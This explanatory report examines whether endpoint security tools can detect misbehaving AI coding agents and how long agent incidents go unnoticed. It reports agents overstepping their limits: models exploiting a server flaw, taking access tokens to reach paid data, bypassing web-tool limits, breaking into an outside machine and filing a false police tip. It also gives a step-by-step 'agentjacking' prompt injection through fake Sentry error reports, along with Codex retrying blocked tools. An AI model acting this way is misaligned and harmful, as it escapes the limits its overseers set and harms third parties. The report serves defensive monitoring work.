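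Most large companies already have EDR on their laptops, but vendors disagree about whether it can detect a misbehaving agent. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) argues that traditional tools watch for malicious processes and miss trusted tools used in untrusted ways. The post promotes the company's own Agentic Endpoint Security and reports no test of any EDR product. In February, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Koi, the company that had claimed the unregistered extension names, for about $400 million to expand this business. Zenity, which also sells security for agents, argues similarly in *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* that EDR was designed to detect malicious processes, which it thinks isn't enough to determine what a coding agent is doing.

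The most specific evidence for this side comes from Tenet Security, whose business is also securing autonomous agents. Its attack, which it calls agentjacking, uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains the steps.

1. The attacker finds a company's Sentry key in the code of its website. The key is public by design and only allows its holder to submit error reports.
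2. The attacker submits a false report containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent takes the command for genuine advice and runs it with the developer's rights.

Tenet reports that the attack worked 85% of the time on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* specifies that this rate comes from controlled tests, so it isn't the share of companies that fell for the attack. SC Media reports separately that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports, but this is an upper limit on the exposed targets in that sample, because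 some may never connect an agent to Sentry. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one particular payload.

Tenet says that EDR misses the attack because there is nothing malicious to detect and nothing in the chain is unauthorised. That is true of the steps up to the command, since the agent may read Sentry and the developer may run programs. But EDR also acts on what a program does afterwards, whoever authorised it. A command that collected Amazon keys and sent them to an unknown server could still set off an alarm, as the transfer did in CrowdStrike's own staged attack. Agents ran the command 85% of the time, which shows that they are easy to steer through an error report, but this figure doesn't measure how often EDR would miss the theft that followed.

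EDR vendors have evidence that their software detects AI agents, perhaps too readily. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) looked at the rules that AI agents triggered on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June. Counted by number of machines, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for 28.8%.

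One popular set of skills for coding agents decrypted saved browser credentials to automate a browsing session. Infostealers also decrypt these credentials. In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse, and Sophos blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another tool that attackers misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. Trying one method after another used to be a good sign of a human intruder, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

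Sophos doesn't give the number of machines, so its percentages describe the mix of alarms, not how common alarms are. It also has an interest in showing that its existing product works. Even so, its examples are hard to reconcile with the word "blind". EDR detects the agent's actions but does not reliably distinguish attacks from legitimate activity.

Elastic, which also sells EDR, found a case that its analysts couldn't settle. In July 2026, Claude Code on a developer's Mac logged in to a web address supplied by a free tunnelling service, opened another tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed a start-up entry to keep everything running. A watchdog checked the connection every 60 seconds. Several of Elastic's rules fired, but the records fit both a developer trying to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere and an intruder building a way in. The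 malicious Claude Code extension of October left much the same traces.

A record of the developer's request would probably have settled the question, and EDR vendors now sell this kind of record as an extension of their products. CrowdStrike says that its existing sensor already captures agents' commands, file activity and connections, but acknowledges that their behaviour can be "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring and controlling agents on the device, and described its presence on hundreds of millions of devices as a structural advantage. This is a commercial argument for extending EDR, just as Palo Alto's is a commercial argument for buying a new product. Microsoft extends Defender in the same way with hook checks, which put an agent's alerts alongside the process, file and login records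 that a security team already uses.

In *Agentic Endpoint Security*, Wermuth agrees that EDR wasn't built for agents, but argues that the new category's label serves the companies making acquisitions. A product that covers only agents would miss a malicious extension that a developer installs by hand. His employer, Safety, sells software that oversees everything developers install, so his definition of the problem also matches his employer's product.

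The two camps disagree less on technical points than their marketing suggests. Both accept that EDR's usual records lack the agent's instructions, and products on both sides supply them. Canale and Soulis's argument about behavioural twins supports the complaint against using EDR alone, since behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent from a script that acts the same way, but it doesn't show that a company needs a new vendor. A company that already pays for EDR could reasonably turn on its agent features first, and ask any rival vendor for detection and false positive rates measured on the company's own sessions.

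### How long abnormal behaviour goes unnoticed

Anthropic found some incidents involving its own agents months late, even though it has better access to their records than almost any of its customers. On 9 October 2026 it reported that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, during internal tests and everyday use by staff. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview got an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used the flaw to run its calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to reach data that the government charges for. Other models submitted real forms or used link shorteners to get round limits on their web tools.

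In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted an invented sighting through the police tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A permissions check would therefore have allowed the action, and a reviewer would have had to compare it with the purpose of the task to see that it was abnormal. Anthropic thinks the model was writing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

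The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic considers the real effects of all these cases minimal. The delay is more worrying than those effects.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside company's machine during a hacking exercise | January 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it in September |
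| The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | Anthropic began its review on 23 July |
| Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 8 October |

The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, a delay the police called "unacceptable". SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* covers the January case, in which the model mistook the outside machine for part of the exercise.

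Anthropic had the records of these sessions all along. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic began its search in July with security tests that were meant to have no internet access, and only later included tests that used live websites. The police tip was in the second group, so Anthropic found it only after widening the search.

The comparison with an ordinary company isn't exact. Anthropic notes that the models in the incidents disclosed in July ran without the monitoring it normally applies to released products, so those delays partly reflect a choice to leave the monitors off. On the other hand, few companies could search hundreds of millions of sessions after the fact.

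*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added to monitor sessions as they run. It looks for a model that aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This would suit the July incidents, where nobody meant the models to be online. It might not have stopped the police tip, because that task was supposed to use live web pages and the model wasn't trying to escape. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

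Real-time checks may miss some kinds of misbehaviour, so a company also needs to be able to search old sessions once it learns what to look for. If it deleted agent logs after 30 days, the record of a tip sent on 18 July would be gone by the time anyone searched for it in September. The logs should go to a server that the agent can't write to, because the agent could alter the copy in the developer's home folder.
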